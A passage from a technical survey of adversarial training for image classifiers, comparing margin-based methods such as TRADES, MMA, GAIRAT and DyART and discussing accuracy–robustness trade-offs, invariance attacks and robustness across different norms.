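With f(x) = 2 and λ = 1, the second term is 0.45 if the lowest score in the ball is 0.5, and 1.89 if the lowest score is −0.5. Zhang and colleagues also bound the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve, and prove that no smaller bound of this form holds for every data distribution.

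The second term compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x, whereas PGD training compares the output at x′ with the correct label. With more than two classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities replaces φ. A smaller value of the constant λ puts more weight on robustness.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of this trade-off. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input is within ε of an edge, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that labels every input positive has natural and robust errors of 50 per cent each. TRADES tends towards the accurate classifier as λ grows and towards the constant one as λ shrinks. In this example, the true label itself changes within ε of every input, and researchers dispute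 whether classifying photographs requires a similar trade-off.

TRADES won a 2018 contest with about 2,000 entries. Its mean ℓ2 perturbation distance, an estimate of the average margin, was 11 per cent larger than the runner-up's. Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 47 per cent for earlier defences. In later tests with AutoAttack, TRADES led PGD training by about one percentage point.

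### The smallest margin and the average margin

Changing the boundary can enlarge some margins while shrinking others. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, compare the minimum margin in the training set with the average margin.

Raising the minimum margin can lower the average margin. Suppose one class has nine points at (0.5, 0) and one at (0.1, 0.3), and the other class has the reflection of each point through the origin. If the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, nine points in ten have an ℓ2 margin of 0.5 and the tenth has a margin of 0.1, so the average is 0.46. The tilted line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0 is exactly 0.3 from every point. No straight line has a larger minimum margin, but the average has fallen to 0.3, a drop of about a third.

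Which line is more robust depends on ε. At ε = 0.2, the tilted line has a robust accuracy of 100 per cent and the vertical line has 90 per cent. At ε = 0.4, the tilted line falls to zero, while the vertical line stays at 90 per cent.

Standard training tends towards the tilted line. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the linear classifier with the largest minimum margin. Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, where they could compute margins exactly. The minimum margin kept rising, while the average margin fell steeply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The average also fell on test images. They saw the same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, using estimated margins.

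This may explain why Mickisch and colleagues found that margins shrink during standard training while accuracy improves. However, the theorem behind this explanation covers only linear classifiers, and Wu and Yu point out that the two margins don't conflict on every dataset.

To counter the decline, Wu and Yu add a reward for the average margin, measured in the network's last hidden layer, and a penalty that limits how much the layers can stretch distances. They cap the reward for each image so that images far from the boundary do not dominate. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy against an ℓ2 PGD attack of size 0.4 was 28.9 per cent with standard training, 47.0 per cent with PGD training and 50.0 per cent with their method.

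Their MNIST results are harder to trust. A convolutional network with standard training was still 87.5 per cent accurate under perturbations of ℓ2 size 2, although its estimated average margin was 1.01. With that average, at most about half of the digits could have margins above 2, so either the estimate was much too low or the attack was failing.

### A separate ε for each image

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduces max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which aims to raise the average margin of correctly classified images. For each image, MMA trains on the nearest boundary point it can find instead of the worst point in a fixed ball.

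To see why this enlarges the margin, let L(δ) be the strongest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score after a change of size δ. The model labels the image correctly while L is negative. If L(δ) = 10δ − 2, the margin is 0.2. Suppose a training step lowers L at δ = 0.2 from zero to −0.5. The model now labels that point correctly, and if the step is small enough, it still labels closer points correctly too. The boundary is then farther away, at 0.25 if the slope is still 10.

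Lowering the loss at a fixed ε gives no such guarantee. With ε = 0.4, the highest value of L in the ball is 2. A training step could halve this to 1 by changing L to 10δ − 3, which moves the boundary out to 0.3. Changing L to 4δ − 0.6 would also halve it, but would move the boundary in to 0.15 and shrink the margin.

Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this. If ε equals the margin, adversarial training on the lead L maximises the margin itself. If ε is smaller, it maximises a lower bound on the margin, and if ε is larger, it maximises an upper bound. Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the margin. In the example with the flatter line, the distance at which L reaches 2 grows from 0.4 to 0.65 while the margin shrinks.

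MMA stores a separate ε for each training image and updates it every time the image comes up:

1. If the network mislabels the unaltered image, train on that image in the ordinary way.
2. Otherwise, run PGD with the stored ε, then use bisection along the resulting direction to find where the label changes.
3. Store the distance to this point as the image's new ε.
4. If the distance is below a cap, train on the boundary point as well as on the unaltered image.

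The cap stops the method from enlarging margins that are already large. The stored ε is only an upper bound on the margin because PGD determines the search direction.

Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during PGD and MMA training. PGD training with ε = 2.5 pushed some margins beyond 2.5 but left many near zero. At the end of training, 37.8 per cent of the PGD margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4 per cent for MMA. This supports the prediction that training with a large fixed ε does little for images with small margins.

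A second prediction concerns the start of training, when margins are small. In ℓ∞, PGD training with ε = 24/255 failed, with only about 10 per cent accuracy even on unaltered images. When Ding and colleagues instead raised ε gradually from zero over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4 per cent on unaltered images and 41.1 per cent under attack at ε = 8/255.

MMA's advantage over PGD training in robust accuracy was small at the usual ε of 8/255 and larger beyond it. MMA with a cap of 32/255 reached 47.2 per cent at 8/255 and 18.9 per cent at 16/255, while a network trained with PGD at 8/255 reached 46.5 and 12.3 per cent. Their accuracy on unaltered images was about the same. TRADES reached 52.9 per cent at 8/255, higher than both. These figures come from repeated PGD attacks, including attacks made for other networks, rather than from AutoAttack.

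### Counting steps to the boundary

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces GAIRAT, which keeps PGD training's fixed ball but gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. The paper argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, so training should concentrate on the images that are easiest to attack.

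The method estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps κ, out of a maximum K, at which the altered image still has the right label. One version gives the image a weight of

(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2.

With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weight is 0.98 for an image that withstands three steps, 0.5 for one that withstands five and 0.02 for one that withstands seven. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch to add up to 1. It weights all images equally at first, because the step counts mean little until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

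In the first results on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 52.0 to 57.8 per cent at the best epoch, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by about one point. At the end of training, the gain against PGD was larger, from 46.7 to 53.8 per cent, which suggested that the method also reduced robust overfitting.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) then repeated the attack on the final network, but multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the loss. This scaling does not move the decision boundary, yet GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8 to 43.9 per cent, while a PGD-trained network's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 52.6 per cent. Under the strongest attack tested on each network, the PGD-trained network was more accurate, at 46.1 per cent against GAIRAT's 43.3. Running ordinary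 PGD for 200 steps barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The step count is a poor substitute for distance even when gradients are reliable. GAIRAT approximates the distance by multiplying the count by the step size. But with steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255, the attack can reach the edge of the cube in four steps. An image that withstands nine steps is not necessarily farther from the boundary than one that withstands five, since the attack may have taken longer to find the right direction.

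When the attack follows unreliable gradients, the errors can become systematic. An image with a nearby boundary then gets a high count and a low weight, so training does little to move that boundary away. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's masked gradients to the weighting, although they did not measure the distance to the boundary for individual images.

### The speed of the boundary

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, calculate how each training step changes an image's margin. Let φ be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image, where φ = 0. If a training step raises φ at x̂, the network now labels that point correctly and the boundary has moved away from the image. The distance it moves depends on how steeply φ changes there, so

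speed = (rate at which training raises φ at x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q.

As in the formula for a linear classifier's margin, q = 2 for distances in ℓ2 and q = 1 for distances in ℓ∞. If one step raises φ at x̂ by 0.03 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 15, the boundary moves away by 0.002 in ℓ∞, or about half a brightness level. A negative speed means the boundary moves closer.

Xu and colleagues applied one step of PGD training to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks and used FAB to find the boundary points. The first network had standard training and no robustness, while the second had adversarial training and 42 per cent accuracy against PGD. The boundary moved closer to 28.8 per cent of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4 per cent in the second, even though these images were in the batch used for that training step.

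This fits the exact measurements by Carlini and colleagues, in which some margins shrank. But a single step doesn't show how a margin changes over a whole training run, since later steps may widen it again. Some conflict between images is also unavoidable when the network uses the same weights for all of them.

DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), proposed by Xu and colleagues, computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the network's weights and uses it to enlarge small margins. Each margin R below a threshold adds e^(−αR)/α to the training loss, and larger margins add nothing. To save computation, DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth approximation. This gives a boundary slightly closer to the image than the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin.

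The exponential cost function prioritizes small margins because its slope is steepest there. This priority is weak on CIFAR-10, where α = 3 and the threshold is 16/255, because the slope at a margin of zero is only 1.2 times the slope at the threshold. The cut-off at the threshold and the exact gradient probably matter more than the shape of the curve.

Among images with margins below 4/255, DyART roughly halved the share that the boundary moved closer to in the standard network, from 29.2 to 15.3 per cent.

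### Gains under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues used each of these methods to train the same architecture on CIFAR-10, then tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MAIL weights images by the correct class's lead in score, and AWP is a comparison method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Change from PGD training at 8/255 |
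|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.7 | 79.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 | – |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 | +1.1 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 74.2 | 44.0 | 13.8 | −9.2 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 76.7 | 38.2 | 7.6 | −15.0 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0 | 77.7 | 50.1 | 17.0 | −3.1 |
| AWP | 84.3 | 78.3 | 53.9 | 20.4 | +0.7 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 79.2 | 54.7 | 20.8 | +1.5 |

DyART is the only method in the table that improves on PGD training at 8/255 with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Its gain is small but larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.2 points. At 16/255, DyART's gain grows to 4.7 points, and TRADES gains 5.5.

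The failures of GAIRAT and MAIL are stronger evidence against their estimates of distance than against the idea of concentrating on small margins. GAIRAT counts attack steps and MAIL uses a difference in class scores, and neither has a fixed relation to distance. MMA is harder to reconcile with the margin view because it does search for the boundary, yet it has lower accuracy than PGD training at every ε in the table.

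Xu and colleagues argue that MMA follows the margin's gradient only indirectly. The correct gradient divides by the steepness of φ at the boundary point, so it gives more weight to images where φ is nearly flat and a small change in score moves the boundary a long way. MMA treats this factor as constant, and its gradient formula does not cover ℓ∞. This explanation is plausible, but DyART also differs from MMA in its cost function and its search for boundary points, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

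The training set-up also affects the comparison. Xu and colleagues used early stopping and averaged the weights over training. Their PGD network reached 53.2 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while Ding and colleagues' PGD network reached only 46.5 per cent under an attack made up of PGD runs. MMA's earlier lead may therefore have depended partly on a weaker baseline.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, DyART raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 16.5 to 18.0 per cent and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. Training data made a much larger difference than the choice of method. With additional artificial training images, DyART reached 63.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, 9.2 points more than without them.

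### Margins that are larger than necessary

An image's margin increases only if the nearest part of the boundary moves away from the image. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training creates unnecessarily large distances to the boundary along certain adversarial directions, and they attribute part of the drop in accuracy to this.

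Suppose the boundary passes 1 unit above an image and 5 units to its right. The classifier mislabels an image of another class that lies 3 units to the right of the first. If the boundary on the right moves in from 5 units to 2, the classifier labels both images correctly, and the first image's margin is still 1.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds training examples with deliberately wrong labels. In the example, an added point 2.5 units to the right, labelled as the other class, would pull the boundary in to less than 2.5 units away. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as TRADES with one more regularisation term. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who proposed HAT, report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness.

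The finding is consistent with the frequency measurements of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. They found that adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 boundary most in directions that the training attacks hardly used.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose a measure that depends on how quickly a network's confidence changes near the boundary. They take a training image that the network assigns to class i and an adversarial example that it assigns to class j, and draw a straight line between them. At each point on the line, g is the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The thickness is the length of the part of the line on which g lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many such pairs:

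thickness = E[ ‖x − x′‖ · (share of the line on which α < g < β) ].

They usually set α = 0 and β = 0.75. If class j has a probability of 0.1, for example, the measured stretch runs from the point where class i also has 0.1 to the point where it has 0.85. The margin is the special case where α = 0, β = 1, and x′ is the nearest boundary point, so the whole line from the image to the boundary counts. Taking the smallest such length instead of the average gives the minimum margin.

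Yang and colleagues tested the measure on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the learning rate, the penalties on large weights, the length of training and the use of cutout, which blanks out patches of the training images. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller accuracy gap between training and test images. The average margin did not rank the networks correctly, and the minimum margin was almost zero for all of them.

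Their comparison is weaker evidence against the margin than it seems, because they estimated margins along the direction of an attack, which gives only an upper bound. The average margin also does not necessarily rank networks in the same order as robust accuracy at a single ε.

Thickness also combines the boundary's geometry with the classifier's confidence. For a two-class linear classifier with logistic probabilities, α = 0 and β = 0.75 give a thickness of ln 7/‖w‖₂, or about 1.95/‖w‖₂. Doubling the weights and the offset halves the thickness without moving the boundary. The correlation between thickness and robustness may therefore arise partly because an overfitted network becomes too confident on its training images.

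Training for thicker boundaries gave modest robustness. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and Yang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it maximises the smallest thickness over ranges of g of equal width. They extended mixup by also blending images with pure noise, which they labelled as a separate class. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 2.0 to 11.7 per cent, far below what PGD training achieves. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose from 78.5 to 83.6 per cent, so the method seems more useful against those.

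### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods also use the margin, though in different parts of training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares strategies for robust training, including a combined loss that penalises margins below a set minimum. As in DyART, the margin is a distance between inputs rather than a difference in score.

*MemLoss* (2025) keeps adversarial examples from earlier epochs and trains on them alongside the current ones. The reasoning is that methods such as PGD training and HAT adjust the boundary using only the latest examples. Old examples might help preserve earlier gains, but they were made for an earlier boundary and may no longer be close to the current one.

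*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a linear example of the flaw that Robey and colleagues found in attacks that maximise cross-entropy. An input (x₁, x₂) has three class scores, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The attack starts at (0, −1), where the first class is correct, and can move the input by up to ε = 0.8 in ℓ2 distance. The decision boundary is 0.71 away, so an attack can succeed. Maximising cross-entropy moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the model still predicts the first class. Maximising a wrong class's lead over the correct class moves the input diagonally to (0.57, −0.43), where the third class beats the first by 0.57 to 0.43.

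*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) uses the margin to detect attacks instead of moving the boundary. It measures the top class's lead in score, which can change by at most L per unit of distance. An attacker who moves a correctly labelled image by at most ε must cross the boundary, where the lead is zero, to change the label, so the wrong class's lead can reach at most Lε. If L = 2 and ε = 0.5, every adversarial example has a lead of at most 1, whichever attack produced it, so a detector that flags all inputs with a lead of 1 or less catches every adversarial example.

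The detectors of He and colleagues had no such guarantee and missed many examples that lay farther past the boundary. However, a detector with the guarantee also wrongly flags unaltered images with small leads. If L is large, as it can be in networks not trained to limit it, the threshold may exceed the leads of most unaltered images. Adversarial training and limits on L can improve detection as well as robustness, because they increase the leads of unaltered images relative to the threshold.

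## How far away the boundary should be

Adversarial training assumes that every point in an image's ε-ball has the same label as the image, and methods that act on the margin also assume that a larger margin is better. Both assumptions are safe for tiny balls but fail for large ones. The right distance to the boundary depends on where the true label changes and on the norm used to measure distance.

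### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the ε-balls around images of different classes overlap, which would rule out perfect robustness. They used four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which has a subset of ImageNet's classes. For every training and test image, they computed the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of another class.

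| Images | ε in their experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius at which training balls first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, three times the value in the table. The balls still don't overlap at that radius, but some do at ε = 0.4. The ℓ2 distances that Kienitz and colleagues measured are also large enough for the usual ε.

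CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so a rule that gives each input the class of the closest training image is accurate and robust on them. If an attacker changes a training image by 0.031, the result is still within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every training image of another class, so the rule gives the right label. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right and withstands any change smaller than r. Its scores also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

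In the theorem, a class contains every image that could occur, not only the ones in the dataset. Suppose a new picture of a dog is 0.5 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.25 from the nearest cat. These distances are consistent with the measured gap, but the nearest-image rule labels the picture a cat. So the theorem removes one possible obstacle to robustness without showing that training can find the robust classifier.

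The experiments suggest that generalisation is the harder part. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network was about 93 per cent accurate against ten-step PGD on the training images, but only 43.5 per cent accurate on the test images. Adding dropout to TRADES, at its most robust setting, raised robust test accuracy from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent and cut the gap between training and test images from 43 to 26 points. Dropout did not raise the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

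### A task where robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03 times the label and standard deviation 1.

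Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time, because the average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03 times the label, which makes the sign wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same attacker can't flip the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

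A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label, so an attacked input with a correct first feature is indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class with an incorrect first feature. Only 5 per cent of unaltered inputs have an incorrect first feature, so a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. On the rest it follows the weak features, and it must do the same on attacked inputs that look identical. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent. For a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent.

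The theorem requires ε to be at least twice the mean of the weak features. At a smaller ε of 0.01, the attack lowers the mean of their average only to 0.02, and the sign of the average is still right 97.7 per cent of the time.

### What each result assumes

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the first feature sometimes doesn't match the label, and the other features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so any input can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this task because it assumes a gap between the classes. The measured distances make that assumption reasonable for the benchmark images, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

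The measured distances do not fully support this conclusion. The nearest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart, yet Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10 per cent of images after attacks of size 0.031. An image can therefore be much closer to one that a person would label differently than to any image of another class in the dataset.

If poor generalisation fully explained why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, we would expect the loss of accuracy to shrink with more data, but the evidence is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on these images when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when data were plentiful. With far larger training sets, however, the loss has shrunk. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model on RobustBench is about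 six percentage points more accurate than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

Recent theory supports both sides, under different assumptions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the trade-off persists with unlimited data, but its classes are normal distributions, which overlap, as in the 2018 example. The models it studies learn a task from labelled examples in their input. They need one example for standard prediction and on the order of √d examples for robust prediction to come equally close to the best possible error.

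*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* describes the 2018 result as one about linear classifiers, although the proof covers every classifier. Its own theorem gives a more optimistic result, that adversarial training moves the Bayes classifier's boundary by at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. But with finite data, the guarantee needs about ε^(−Cd) training points, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1, C = 2 and ten dimensions, that is 10²⁰ points, so the theorem gives no practical assurance for images with 3,072 dimensions.

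### A new class inside the ball

A network can also be too robust. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that one can change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then looked for such failures inside the ε-ball and found more of them in networks trained to be robust.

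An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered by at most ε that people now assign to a different class, while the network still gives it the original label. The decision boundary is too far from the original image, whereas in the usual adversarial example it is too close. For example, if the smallest change that makes a 3 look like a 5 has size 0.25, a network that is robust at ε = 0.3 must still classify the altered image as a 3.

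Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their automated attack takes training digits of other classes, shifts and rotates them slightly, and finds the one closest to the test digit. It then alters the test digit to resemble that one, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

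Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people gave the digit the same new label. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two. The ℓ0 attack in the table limits how many pixels it changes, and it changed 26 on average in its successful examples.

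| Digits | Share that people gave a new label (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88 |
| ℓ0, automated | 55 |

The researchers then gave the successful automated examples to several networks. At ε = 0.3, a network with standard training matched the people's labels on 33 per cent of them, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues matched none. That is a difference of only seven images out of 21. But the difference was in the same direction in the other tests, and in a series of networks trained with increasing ε, agreement with people fell as ε rose. Even training with ε below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these attacks than one with no defence.

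A proof of robustness does not protect a network against changes that alter the label people would choose. One network in the study was proven to keep at least 87 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that ε, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy treats the original label as right everywhere in the ball.

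MNIST's pixels are nearly binary, which helps explain how a network can keep predicting the original label. At ε = 0.4, rounding every pixel at 0.5 still recovers a purely black and white digit exactly, even if the perturbed image looks like another digit to a person. Above ε = 0.5, recovery is impossible because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

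Excessive robustness doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy because the dataset contains none of these in-between digits. Tramèr and colleagues add that a dataset can contain features that are both robust and misleading. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST. When they also rotated and shifted the training digits, robust networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with a large ε still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

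They chose MNIST because networks trained on other image datasets were not robust to large changes. On CIFAR-10, smaller changes are enough to alter the label. They cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. That is slightly less than 27/255, the radius at which balls around training images of different classes first touch, so the measured gap between classes overstates the safe ε on CIFAR-10 too.

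### Distance to a known true boundary

Nobody knows exactly where the true label of a photograph changes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids this problem by generating 60-by-60-pixel images of curves, where the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of hidden numbers determines each curve, so a program can compute the correct label and recompute it after any change to those numbers.

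To estimate an image's distance from the true boundary, they ran PGD on the hidden numbers at nine perturbation sizes and recorded the smallest at which the true label changed. This gives an upper bound on the distance, as attacks on pixels do. They took the gradients from a network trained on another family of curves so the search would be less likely to share the errors of the network under study.

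After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75 per cent accurate. Most of its ordinary mistakes were on hard images. Of the images it mislabelled, 53 per cent were within the smallest tested distance of the boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all images. Many showed curves whose crossing is difficult to see.

Pixel attacks, however, cut accuracy to 12.9 per cent with an ℓ2 change of 0.15, which is less than one brightness level per pixel if spread evenly. The images the network then misclassified were about as far from the true boundary as images in general. The network's boundary was therefore close to almost every image, including many whose true label was clear. When the attack could change only the hidden numbers, accuracy never fell below 94.8 per cent.

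Training with Gaussian noise on the pixels raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.9 to 92.8 per cent. The remaining errors were concentrated near the true boundary, much like ordinary mistakes, so Kindermans and Staats call them excusable. They don't expect noise training to work as well on photographs, where the same kind of training had helped much less. Even on their own curves, doubling the number of pixels per side while keeping the same change per pixel lowered accuracy under attack to 88.5 per cent.

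The experiment suggests that the right margin varies from image to image. A curve that almost touches itself should be close to the boundary, and one with no near-crossing should be far from it. A single ε for the whole dataset can be too large for the first kind and too small for the second. We can't use the measured distances to choose ε, because they were measured in the hidden activations and ε applies to pixels.

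### One norm says little about another

The formulas for linear classifiers show how much the norm can matter. Take two classifiers for MNIST-sized images with 784 pixels. The first has a weight of 1 on every pixel and gives an image a score of 78.4. The second has a weight of 1 on a single pixel and zero on the rest, and it gives the image a score of 0.5.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | Pixels an attacker must change |
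|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1 | 2.8 | at least 79 |
| One weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second classifier is five times as robust in ℓ∞ but less than a fifth as robust in ℓ2. The last column assumes that an attacker can change a pixel by up to 1. An ℓ∞ margin of r implies only that the ℓ2 margin is between r and √d times r, and √d is 28 for MNIST.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured this for real networks. They ran many attacks in each norm and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The table gives the median. One network rounds every pixel to black or white but was not trained adversarially. The last two rows are ABS models, which Schott and colleagues proposed. These models learn to generate each digit class and choose the class that best accounts for the image.

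| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Standard network with rounding | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| ABS with rounding | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

PGD training quadrupled the median ℓ∞ distance but increased the ℓ2 distance by only about a quarter, and it reduced the number of pixels an attacker had to change from nine to four. Changing four pixels completely has an ℓ∞ size of 1, far outside the ball used in training. Rounding alone gave the same median ℓ∞ distance, although the PGD-trained network was more accurate at ε = 0.3, with 88 per cent against 64.

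Mądry and colleagues had reported much more ℓ2 resistance than Schott and colleagues later found, with good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. But they tested with PGD, which relies on gradients, and the network's pixel thresholds mask gradients. When Schott and colleagues tested the network, the median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was 4.8 with an ℓ2 version of PGD, 9.0 with DeepFool, and 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's labels. On the standard network, all three attacks gave 1.1 or 1.2. Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of about 4.5 could confuse people, so a true ℓ2 margin of that size would have been too large for some digits anyway.

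Training with a larger ε in one norm can even reduce robustness in another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing ℓ∞ limits. They scored each network by its accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against the same attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks trained on, including ℓ1 changes, warping, and artificial fog and snow.

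| Training ε (brightness levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Every kind of robustness improves up to about four levels. Going from 8 to 16 levels raises only the ℓ∞ score and lowers the other three figures. Training against ℓ2 changes did better on the unseen attacks, with a best score of 50.7. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found boundaries that were needlessly far away in some directions. Together, these results are good evidence that pushing the boundary out in one norm makes the model worse in other ways.

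### Several norms at once, and perceptual distance

More recent tests find the same weakness in current defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten RobustBench models in several norms. Robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than in ℓ∞ when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points lower in each model's worst norm. For models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the worst norm was consistently ℓ1.

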